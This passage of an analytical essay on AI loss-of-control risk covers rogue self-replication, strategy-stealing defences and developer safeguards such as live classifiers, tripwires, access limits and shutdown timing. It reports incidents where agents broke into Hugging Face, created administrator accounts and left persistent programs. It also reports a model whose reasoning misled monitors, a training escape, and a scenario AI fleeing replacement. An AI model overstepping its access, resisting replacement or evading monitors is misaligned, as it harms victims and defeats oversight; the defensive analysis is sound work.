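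Another important limit was that the Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen's weights, because their own are not publicly available. An Opus agent that did this in the real world would leave behind a weaker model, which on Palisade's figures would be worse at making the next copy. An agent built on an open model could avoid this problem by copying its own weights.

Whether copies spread depends on how quickly people remove them. Suppose each copy makes a new one every hour on average, and defenders find and remove each copy after two hours on average. If copying and removal happen at random, the chance that a single escaped copy and all its descendants die out is

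removal rate ÷ copying rate = 0.5 ÷ 1 = 50 percent.

A single escape leads to about 400 copies on average after 12 hours (e⁶), although half of such outbreaks eventually die out. An outbreak that starts with ten copies has only about a one in a thousand chance of dying out (0.5¹⁰). If defenders instead remove each copy after half an hour on average, every outbreak eventually dies out. The early minutes therefore matter far more than the later ones, and a defender who stops one outbreak may have been lucky.

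Once a failing system has copied itself, removing the original no longer ends the incident. The copies can also communicate, divide the work and share whatever they learn, so an uncoordinated failure in one instance can become a coordinated failure across many.

However, the copies might not share the original's aims. If an instance went wrong because of an unlucky sequence of random choices, a fresh copy of the same weights would probably behave normally. To spread the failure, the original would also have to pass on its instructions or its record. Palisade's agents did copy their prompt to the new machine, so this isn't a serious technical obstacle, but a random failure still spreads less easily than one caused by the weights.

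*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, an alternative version of the scenario used in Krueger's exercise, describes how rogue AIs might spread by copying themselves. The spread starts in mid-2026, after someone releases a capable model openly. By November there are about 100,000 rogue AIs. About 70 percent are trying to earn money, 20 percent are conducting cyberwarfare, and only 3 percent have destructive goals. Governments can't remove them all without closing most data centres, which would cost too much, so they pursue the most harmful ones first. The population reaches about a million in early 2027, after a stronger model leaks.

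The most dangerous event in the story is still the escape of a single AI, Agent-4. In October 2027 it learns that its developer is about to replace it, breaks out and starts building an even more capable successor. The United States and China respond by building an aligned superintelligence together. The successor eventually accepts a settlement that gives it territory in space, and humanity survives, even though the story is very pessimistic.

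The scenario's early dates were too soon. November 2026 has passed, and no one has found a rogue population close to 100,000. The same events could still happen later, but the missed date is a reason to be wary of the rest of the timetable.

### Strength in numbers

*AI could defeat all of us combined*, by Holden Karnofsky of the blog Cold Takes, bases its argument on how many copies of an AI could be run. He imagines a developer that builds an AI able to do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that the developer could use the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent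 more hardware.

Karnofsky sets aside the question of why these systems would attack and assumes that they coordinate against people. Switching off the servers would hinder them, but he expects a large population of them to find safe places to run. For example, they could persuade or pay people to buy property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing normal work.

A lone system starts without most of these advantages. The hundreds of millions of copies in Karnofsky's example exist because the developer has the hardware and chooses to run them. A single escaped copy would have to double about 28 times to match them. At the pace in Palisade's simulator, this would take about a day, but only if the copy could find hundreds of millions of suitable machines with poor security. If it had to earn the money for its hardware and doubled once a month, it would need more than two years,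 and someone would probably notice the chip purchases.

The most doubtful part of Karnofsky's argument is the assumption that AI systems all over the world would coordinate, including the ones that people are using for protection. An escaped system that copies itself wouldn't need this, because it could build a group out of copies that already share its aims. Its main difficulty would be getting enough hardware.

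Karnofsky considers a single escape in a world where people have deliberately kept AI rare. He thinks one AI might then be especially dangerous because it would have little competition for computing power. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a situation, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A few copies of the AI with human allies could look from outside like a group of traders renting servers. The unplugged data centres in Krueger's exercise would create the same danger once reconnected, unless people had first found the hidden AI or secured the machines against it.

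### Would other AI systems protect people?

If one copy goes rogue and a million others don't, the million could help stop it. They would be as capable as the rogue copy and would have much more hardware. This is the best reason to think an uncoordinated failure is less dangerous than a coordinated one.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) sets out a general version of this idea. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain long-term influence, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. The name comes from a game theory argument that in some symmetrical games the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method.

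Suppose people with loyal AI systems own 99 percent of the world's computers, factories and money, and a rogue AI owns 1 percent. If the rogue AI can grow by building chip factories, the people with loyal systems can build them too. Neither side gains on the other, so the rogue AI ends up with about 1 percent of the influence.

Christiano told the commenter Wei Dai that he meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument. Wei Dai thought it would be better described as a goal, because it is true only if developers know how to build loyal systems about as capable as disloyal ones, and if people let those systems use equivalent strategies quickly enough.

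Wei Dai doubts that these conditions fit together, because a system that stays under human correction has to respect its users' mistakes, while a rogue AI can exploit them. Users may also fail to understand a subtle strategy that a rogue AI could use, and so never approve an equivalent one for their own AI. Christiano replied that users needn't choose the strategy. They could ask for something broader, such as resources and influence to use later as they wished, and the AI would know as much as its rivals about how to get them. This answers the objection about subtle strategies only if users can trust the AI's judgement about things they can't check.

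Even if the assumption is true, it only protects people's share of influence. A rogue AI doesn't need clean air or food, so it could threaten people in ways they couldn't usefully copy. According to Krueger, in Christiano's worst case, loyal AI systems would store human minds on computers until the fighting is over. Krueger finds this "dodgy", and most people presumably wouldn't count it as a successful defence.

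Krueger mainly objects to where the strategy leads. If people only let their AI systems carry out simple orders, such as shooting a particular robot, they may lose to an opponent that plans the whole conflict at superhuman speed. To keep up, they would have to hand the war effort to AI. They might then have to keep building stronger systems indefinitely, in case a rogue one was still hiding. Each new system could also go rogue. Krueger would prefer continued restraint, with people taking as much time as they need before each increase in AI power.

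In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) is also pessimistic about defence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Byrnes argues that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones because attacking is easier than defending, people wouldn't trust the good ones enough, and the good ones would have limited resources. One of the few solutions he thinks might work is to use friendly AGIs that people can't correct, which would be the transfer of power that worries Krueger.

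There may be an option between relying on general AI and switching everything off. In a preliminary study, Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three ways the United States could act alone against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. Two of them, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and a global internet shutdown, would do enormous harm to the people they were meant to protect. The third is to hunt the rogue AI with specialised AI tools. A tool that can only search for hidden copies would be less dangerous than a general AI if it failed, but it might be easier to evade.

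A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, a sceptical post about AI doom, thinks that to control the world, one agent would have to outperform nearly all other agents, human and AI. The commenter considers this extremely unlikely because specialists tend to beat generalists. Another participant replied that even an unspecialised AI might eventually surpass the best human specialists. This may be true, but it doesn't explain how the AI would surpass other AI systems that were improving at the same time.

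The strategy-stealing argument is most convincing when only one copy fails, because the other copies are then numerous, equally capable and already running. It is much less convincing if the escaped system is well ahead of all the others, or if they share its fault. The OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face show that copies sometimes follow a failing one when they should oppose it. Krueger's players also found that switching everything off removes the defenders too.

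### Severe disruption and permanent catastrophe

Even a successful attack on a whole country's power supply would not by itself be the end of humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, separate three permanent outcomes from disasters that people could recover from:

- extinction, when no humans are left alive
- irreversible collapse, when survivors can never rebuild a viable civilisation
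- permanent disempowerment, when people may be alive and even prosperous but have lost any realistic way to influence the future.

A long blackout, a societal collapse and human extinction each need their own explanation. If an AI cut off a country's electricity for a month, it would also have to keep engineers from repairing the grid and other countries from sending help to cause a collapse. Extinction would require still more, because people live all over the world and some depend very little on modern infrastructure. Evidence that an AI could complete one of these steps doesn't show that it could complete the rest.

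Sienicki and Sienicki express the risk from an acute catastrophe as

p(catastrophe) × (1 − Q),

where Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes once the catastrophe has happened. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and Q is 95 percent, the chance of a permanent disaster is 0.5 percent. Halving the chance of catastrophe would reduce this to 0.25 percent. Raising Q to 99 percent would reduce it to 0.1 percent. Gradual disempowerment needs a separate term, because it could happen without any acute catastrophe. These figures are only examples, and the paper gives no estimates of its own.

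A rogue AI could make Q much lower than it would be after an accident, because a hidden AI might sabotage repairs, while nothing attacks the crews repairing a power grid after a storm. Past recoveries from natural disasters could therefore make people too optimistic. The risk of sabotage also makes it very important whether the AI is still running after its first attack.

The paper also describes what an AI would need to act independently on this scale. Besides general ability, the relevant factors are how freely the system can act, what it has access to, how long it can keep operating and how well it can plan against opposition. A fairly weak model that controls a dangerous machine may do more harm than a brilliant one without access to anything important.

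### How far today's systems could get

The most useful evidence about whether a failing system could survive efforts to stop it comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it.

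METR let companies withdraw quietly and admits leaving out some unflattering claims it couldn't firmly support, so its account may be somewhat too favourable to the companies. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* adds that the agents lacked the strategic judgement and reliability to withstand a serious investigation. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR made its assessment before the July incident in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, so the assessment shouldn't be read as a limit on what agents can do now.

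| Claim about a single system | Does it hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| It can break into a real organisation | Yes, Claude instances have done so |
| It can start copies of a model on other machines | Yes, in tests on weakly defended machines |
| It can start a small rogue deployment inside an AI company | Plausible since early 2026 |
| It can grow for months while people are actively searching for it | Not shown, and probably needs a stronger system |
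| It can defeat people who have AI systems of similar ability | Needs a much stronger system |
| It can permanently prevent humanity from recovering | Needs a much stronger system |

A criminal group could also give its AI agent the targets, money and rented servers that today's systems lack on their own. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts worried less about an out-of-control AI than about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques.

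## What should a developer's security plan assume?

By late 2026, single agents had broken into real organisations, but nobody had shown that one could survive months of active searching. A developer that stops a failing run early can therefore still prevent most of the damage. What it should prepare depends on how it expects its models to fail:

| Assumption | Monitoring | Access limits | Response |
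|---|---|---|---|
| Harm builds up gradually | Track trends across many users and months | Limit which jobs and decisions AI takes over | Change policies or training, and keep people able to do the work |
| Several instances coordinate | Look for messages, shared files and related actions across runs | Give instances separate accounts, storage and networks | Stop the whole group and remove whatever it left behind |
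| One instance fails suddenly | Check every run's actions as they happen | Give each instance only what its task needs | Block the action or stop the run automatically, then investigate |

A developer has to prepare for both kinds of failure. Checking each action as it happened would probably not have stopped the harmless-looking note that started OpenAI's message board. Searching for messages passed between runs would have found nothing in the four Claude incidents.

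A sudden failure leaves the least time to react, so the developer has to assume that any run may do the worst thing its access allows, even if the model has no record of misbehavior.

### Why clean tests can't rule out rare failures

Suppose a model fails dangerously in a fraction p of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that n test runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean result reasonably well, statisticians look for the rate at which such a result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

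(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, and the shortcut is known as the rule of three.

| Clean test runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in a million real runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure takes about three million clean runs. If each run lasted ten hours, 10,000 agents in parallel would need about four months. By then the developer might have replaced the model, and the new version would need its own tests.

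A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n. If the people or programs reviewing the tests notice only half of all failures, finding none gives a bound of 6 ÷ n. Small tests provide very little information. In AISI's July tests, five models had no incidents in a combined 44 runs. Even if one model had made all 44, its true failure rate could have been nearly 7 percent.

The test runs must also resemble real use, which is harder to achieve than a large number of runs. Three million short runs would not help much if a problem appeared only in long ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. When a limited group of employees used it, they saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

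Testing is still good at finding common failures. About 300 clean runs rule out a failure rate above 1 percent, and tests that include impossible tasks or missing tools can reveal a problem much sooner. But no realistic number of tests can justify giving an agent so much access that even one failure in a million would be intolerable.

### The time budget

Once a run starts to go wrong, the developer has to act before serious harm occurs:

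detection time + decision time + shutdown time < time until serious harm.

The dates in OpenAI's technical report show how much the available time depends on which sign the developer notices. At 04:38 UTC on July 11, a Hugging Face server first disclosed confidential data to the agents. Counting back from that moment gives:

| Sign that staff could have acted on | Time left |
|---|---|
| Network alert on June 27 | About two weeks |
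| First internet access after the restart (July 8, 00:06) | About 3 days 5 hours |
| First note on the new message board (July 8, 16:01) | About 2 days 13 hours |
| Working Hugging Face logins on the board (July 10, 09:41) | About 19 hours |
| Upload of the file used in the attack (July 11, 04:35) | 3 minutes |

On June 27, OpenAI detected the activity in time, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After the tests resumed on July 7, detection was too slow, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents did not come until July 19.

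A developer's security plan should assume that automatic shutdown can fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes how an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot on September 20 while trying to answer a research question. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Little harm seems to have followed, but an agent with the same access could have spent nearly three hours attempting something more harmful.

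OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month before this escape, gives targets for all three stages. The goal is to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. A newer system stops the model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to pause. The three targets add up to just over an hour.

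Responding within an hour would have been fast enough for every sign in the table except the last. It would have been too slow for Claude Opus 4.7, which probably took 7 to 25 minutes to go from finding a real company to downloading its users' addresses. A developer can handle failures this fast only by blocking actions automatically or making harm take longer.

Slowing an agent down is often easy. Suppose a company has a million customer records and an agent can download 10,000 a minute. The agent could take them all in 100 minutes, but with a limit of 100 records a minute it would need about a week. The company can set this limit without predicting why an agent might want the records.

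### Limiting what an instance can reach

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends focusing on a system's surroundings, because researchers understand too little about which abilities and tendencies inside a model lead to a loss of control. It asks developers and users to consider where a system works, what resources it could use to affect the world, and what it is allowed to do with them. For each resource, the playbook asks whether the task needs it and what else the system could do with it.

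The security principle of least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions needed for the job. An agent that pays invoices might need to read bills and pay approved suppliers up to a daily limit, but it doesn't need to add suppliers or change bank details. If the limit works, the company loses at most one day's limit even in the worst failure. A hundred copies with a shared fault could lose a hundred times as much, so the company also needs a limit on their combined spending.

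Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved alignment, systems might occasionally malfunction for other reasons. Access limits are useful whatever the cause of an agent's failure. However, Stix and colleagues point out that a very capable system might persuade a poorly informed user to give it more access.

Network limits also have to cover indirect routes to the internet. In July, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal service that had one. OpenAI removed that service from its research environment and now bars high-risk work from reaching the internet through any intermediate system. By late October, it had also moved the training of its most advanced models to an offline environment, which it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

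Before the July disclosures, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to have the model look for ways out under close supervision. They should also confirm that each task has a solution. Models should be told not to use the internet, which is safer than telling them that no internet is available. The models in the Claude incidents had been falsely told that it was unavailable.

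A useful agent can't stay offline forever. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes three stages for a model: research, use by employees and release to customers. When employees start using a new model, it has access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI calls this move out of isolation a major change in risk. Offline training prevents a rare failure from reaching outsiders during research, but the model may then first connect to the live internet when it also has access to the company's systems.

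### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

Someone who reads 10 percent of old records will miss a single bad run nine times out of ten, though sampling is a reasonable way to look for gradual changes. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic has since built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones, to monitor evaluations as they run. It checks for attempts to probe or leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has added a similar classifier to its higher-risk training environments.

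OpenAI has a comparable tool called auto-review, which uses a second model to check actions that need special permission. In early experiments on records from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The company had been using the tool in its products, but not in the evaluation that led to the attack.

Some harmful plans consist of actions that each look acceptable alone. For example, an agent might copy a file to a shared folder, change the folder's settings an hour later and then send someone a link. OpenAI's automated investigators therefore examine the whole sequence as well as the latest action. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents with its newer safeguards, they caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be minor.

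One of these supposedly minor cases deserves more concern. An agent noticed a resource was missing and began exploring other machines, and it tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. Nothing serious followed, but the Hugging Face attack also began with agents looking around after they couldn't get what they needed. Judging severity only by the immediate result makes some early warnings look unimportant.

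### False alarms

Suppose one action in a million is dangerous, and a detector catches 99 percent of dangerous actions but wrongly flags one harmless action in every thousand. In a million actions, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and usually one real one. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, a reviewer will need about 83 hours to check them all, and may well become careless by the second day.

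Adding a slower, more thorough detector can reduce this problem. If the second detector dismisses 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps 95 percent of the real ones, people will see about ten false alarms per million actions. Together, the two detectors will still catch about 94 percent of dangerous actions, as long as they don't tend to miss the same ones. OpenAI uses this kind of arrangement, with classifiers that need little compute examining the model's internal activity at every token and passing suspicious cases to systems that need more.

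Tripwires are another way to reduce false alarms. A company might leave a fake administrator password where no legitimate task would need it, so that any attempt to use it is worth investigating. OpenAI has added tripwires of this general kind, although they only catch agents that happen to touch them.

People can also dismiss a valid warning. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed alerts about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing an alert. The reviewers checked tasks before or during training, under less time pressure than someone watching a live attack.

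### Who stops a run at the first alert?

A developer should stop a run if

chance that the alarm is real × cost of the harm > cost of stopping.

If stopping a run costs $20,000 and a break-in would cost $20 million, the run should stop whenever the chance of a real problem exceeds one in a thousand. In the example with two detectors, roughly one alarm in twelve is real, which is far above that threshold, so staff should stop the run at every alarm even though most alarms will be false. They should not wait until a real problem seems more likely than not.

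The losses from stopping an evaluation and from letting it run often fall on different parties. OpenAI would have borne the loss from stopping an evaluation in June, while Hugging Face suffered much of the damage from the attack in July. A developer that counts only its own losses will set the threshold for stopping too high.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule improves on its decision in June because staff now have to prove that an alarm is false to continue the run, rather than prove that something is wrong. But the rule still lets the agent work while they investigate, whereas Anthropic's live classifier ends the task first, which is safer when harm could happen quickly. If the developer has saved the run's state, a person can restart it after a false alarm.

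Someone also needs clear authority to act at any hour. OpenAI is writing clearer rules about when employees must escalate a concern, which teams respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It is also working on tools that would end an evaluation if nobody answers an alert quickly.

Who can restart a run matters as much as who can stop it. When OpenAI resumed testing in early July, agents were back on the internet within a day. A rule that let any responder stop a run but required someone outside the project to approve restarting it would have given people another chance to ask about the message board.

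### Stopping the model and cleaning up

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system behind the company's 35-second limit. The system tracks every research task that uses a model and can stop the output centrally, without relying on each researcher to have written a working stop command. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay, which comes from computers storing permission checks for a short time. If Control Room itself fails, model output stops.

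Engineers call this last feature failing safe. A train's brakes can work in a similar way, coming on when they lose air pressure. The disadvantage is that a fault in Control Room could interrupt valuable research when no model has done anything wrong. That risk seems acceptable for an experimental model, but the decision would be harder with an agent that helps run a hospital.

A developer's security plan should assume that programs and accounts a model has created may remain active after the model is stopped. During the July attack, agents left a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new orders every five seconds. It would have kept running after the agents were shut down, although they could no longer have sent it orders. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas they had used for messages.

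A response plan needs a list of everything an agent could have changed, including accounts, passwords, scheduled tasks and files on other companies' machines. Staff should also know whom to call at those companies. OpenAI did not connect its own investigation with Hugging Face's until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

### Layers that don't share a weakness

The earlier three-layer calculation showed that one shared weakness can undo most of the benefit of several safeguards. Anthropic says it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, nothing else was in place to stop the models.

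OpenAI now separates research models from the internet in three ways. A sandbox limits what the model's program can do, a virtual machine separates it from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts off the whole cluster. After the September escape, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers. It also tries to stop an agent that has taken over one part of the system from changing its own network limits.

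These layers could still share a weakness if one administrator account controlled them all, or if someone configured them all from the same mistaken instruction. A developer can look for such weaknesses by asking what would happen if one password leaked, one supplier's software failed or one employee made a mistake. Two layers that would fail together in any of these cases should count as one.

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can fail if that reasoning is misleading or uninformative. Mythos 5's explanations misled one of Anthropic's monitors, and training could make the reasoning less informative. Anthropic normally avoids training on this reasoning because a model might learn to hide what it is thinking, but it discovered that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of runs. A network block doesn't depend on what the model writes, and a monitor can catch harmful actions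 that the block allows, so combining the two is better than using two monitors that read the same text.

OpenAI also has its strongest models attack the new barriers. The results it published in October included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. Such tests can reveal these routes before anyone is harmed. But a test with today's best model is weaker evidence of what its successor will find, so the developer has to repeat it with each new model before relying on the barriers.

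### Pauses and safety cases

Both companies stopped some of their work during 2026:

| When | Company | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments, for about a month |
| Summer | Anthropic | Cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk training for several weeks |
| Announced August 18 | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
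| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| October | Anthropic | Live internet access in all internal evaluations |

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at a task, so a flawed task can reward cheating. During the April pause, Anthropic found problems in more than 10 percent of the training environments it was using. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model had not behaved as badly before that training. Pausing to fix training can therefore reduce the number of failures that reach the other safeguards.

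A pause is useful only if something important changes before work resumes. OpenAI's short pause in early July did not change the agents' behavior. In September it decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with more alignment work, which is a much stronger response to a fault that may lie in the weights. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones.

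OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training run on a frontier model. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are organised, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, and acknowledges that they are hard to bring up to those industries' standards because new and unexpected behaviour appears at each level of ability.

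One reason for the difficulty is that, by the rule of three, 10,000 clean runs can't support a claim in a safety case that only one run in a million fails. The developer would have to argue instead that even a failing run couldn't do serious harm, because the instance has limited access and other systems would stop it quickly. Those claims are easier to test, since an engineer can try to cross a network boundary or time a shutdown without waiting for a rare failure.

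### What the changes cost

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that customers won't pay for the monitoring, and that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its computing it monitors. If it monitored half, its total computing use would rise by about 10 percent. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring and paused most new features. Large companies can spare the computing power and staff more easily than small ones.

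Offline tests are also less realistic. They can't show how an agent would treat a live website, and the agent may recognise a copied one as a test. Anthropic and AISI already disagree about whether newer Claude models behave better or just recognise tests. A cautious developer could begin with offline tests, then allow access to a few real sites whose owners have agreed, with live blocking and a person watching. This would be slower and still couldn't reproduce everything an agent might find on the open internet.

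If a model loses its reward during training whenever a monitor blocks it, it may learn to avoid the monitor rather than to behave well. Anthropic says it modified its training classifier to avoid encouraging this, but hasn't shown how well the change works over a long training run.

Many of the new measures target the kinds of failure seen in the summer's incidents, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different. The next failure could involve an agent with legitimate access that changes medical records or sends a false order to a supplier without trying to escape its sandbox. A detector for sandbox escapes would miss this, but limits on permissions and spending would help.

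Staff can test the plan without guessing what would cause a failure. They can choose an agent at random, assume that it will do the most harmful thing its permissions allow in the next ten minutes, and ask who or what would stop it. If the answer depends on someone noticing an email, the plan isn't ready for a sudden failure.

### Doubts inside the companies

Some employees doubt that these measures will be enough. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on November 24 that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). A summary by Faisal (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, adds that some sources called the most advanced models impossible to contain or control, even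 in internal tests.

The report is good evidence of serious disagreement inside the companies, but it doesn't show how many employees share these fears or what the models did. OpenAI's published tests lend the concern some support, because its own agents found ways through hardened barriers. Engineers can close the routes they find and test again, so the tests don't show that containment is impossible. The main uncertainty is whether engineers can do this faster than new models find other routes.

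According to Faisal, employees are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models. Keeping a model inside the company would prevent customers from misusing it and reduce the number of runs, but it would not remove the danger from a single failing instance. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and only a few of its employees had used the model.

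## What should governments and infrastructure operators prepare for?

A hospital, bank or power company needs a response plan that works before anyone knows the cause of the damage. The developer of a failing model can look up what its agents have been doing, but an organization the agents reach has only its own records. It may spend days on repairs before it learns that an AI was responsible, or whose AI it was.

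### What Hugging Face knew as a victim

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, three days after locking out OpenAI's agents. The disclosure gives a good idea of how much a technically skilled victim can work out alone.

| Question | Answer on July 16 | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| What broke in? | An autonomous system of AI agents | Agents from an OpenAI test |
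| Which model did it use? | Unknown | Mainly an unreleased OpenAI model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What did it reach? | Some internal datasets and several logins | Private source code as well |
| Did it reach customers' data? | Still checking | A fuller report on July 27 covered customer content |
| Which other services did it use? | Unnamed public services | Accounts on four outside services |

The company could tell from more than 17,000 recorded actions, spread over many short-lived computing environments, that agents were responsible, but not whether they ran on a commercial or open model. It also assumed, reasonably but wrongly, that a deliberate attacker was behind them.

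Hugging Face called in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. A language model that sorts security alerts had helped detect the intrusion, and the company then used AI agents to read the whole record of the attack in hours, which would normally take days.

Commercial models blocked much of this second job because investigating an attack means submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen logins in the record inside the company.

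Willison (2026) worries in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that such filters may make people less safe overall. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures, and advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before an incident. Relaxing the filters for anyone who reports an emergency wouldn't work, because attackers would report emergencies too. Developers could instead verify hospitals, utilities and security firms in advance and give them special accounts for this work. A water company with two IT staff is unlikely to maintain its own model, but an industry body could keep one ready for all its members.

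The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### Several failures in one week

Hugging Face at least knew that someone had broken in. In mid-November 2026, people had to interpret a run of failures with no obvious intruder. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the following:

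| Date | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft 365 | Hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
| November 13 | US air traffic, for over four hours | Malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase payments | Software bug |
| November 16 | United Airlines departures | System outage |
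| November 17 | Apple's App Store and music service | Internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott's website and app sign-ins | Technical issue |
| November 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance |

*Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that many people suspected AI or a coordinated attack, and that the outages set off panic buying. The Trump administration said it had "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hostile actors had caused them. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as the cause of its own.

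Seven outages in a week look less suspicious once we allow for chance. If large outages happened independently at an average rate of two a week, about 0.45 percent of weeks, or one in 220, would have seven or more. But the chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 21 percent. Reporters also look harder for outages after the first few. Marriott's sign-in problem would probably not have made national news in an ordinary week.

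A shared pressure can make these clusters much more common even if no outage causes another. If the average rose from two outages a week to three, a week with at least seven would come about once in 30 weeks. Hurried patching could create this kind of pressure. In October, researchers using AI found flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and the NSA told organisations to install the fixes immediately or go offline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems, including at the NSA, did "not come back up" because of this patching.

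Officials have attributed only one of the seven outages to patching, so blaming AI for the whole week would be a mistake. Assuming that nothing hostile was happening would also have been a mistake, since news broke on November 24 of a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system. Nobody has connected the attack to the outages, but an agency busy reassuring the public about routine faults could easily overlook a real intrusion.

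Before an operator knows the cause of a failure, it can save its records where the failing system can't change them, cut connections it doesn't need, and move urgent work to a backup. Undoing the latest update is riskier because it may reopen a security hole or make the failure worse, as it did when Knight Capital's staff removed new code and increased the firm's losses. To find out whether several failures share a cause, someone has to compare the organisations involved. A government office could do this quickly if each organisation reported when the trouble began, what it had changed recently, which suppliers it used and which AI models could act on its systems.

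### Reports that others can search

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their cases on July 20, partly by comparing the Hugging Face logins that OpenAI had found among its agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins because the intruder had taken them. OpenAI says Hugging Face's investigation also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI's agents had used.

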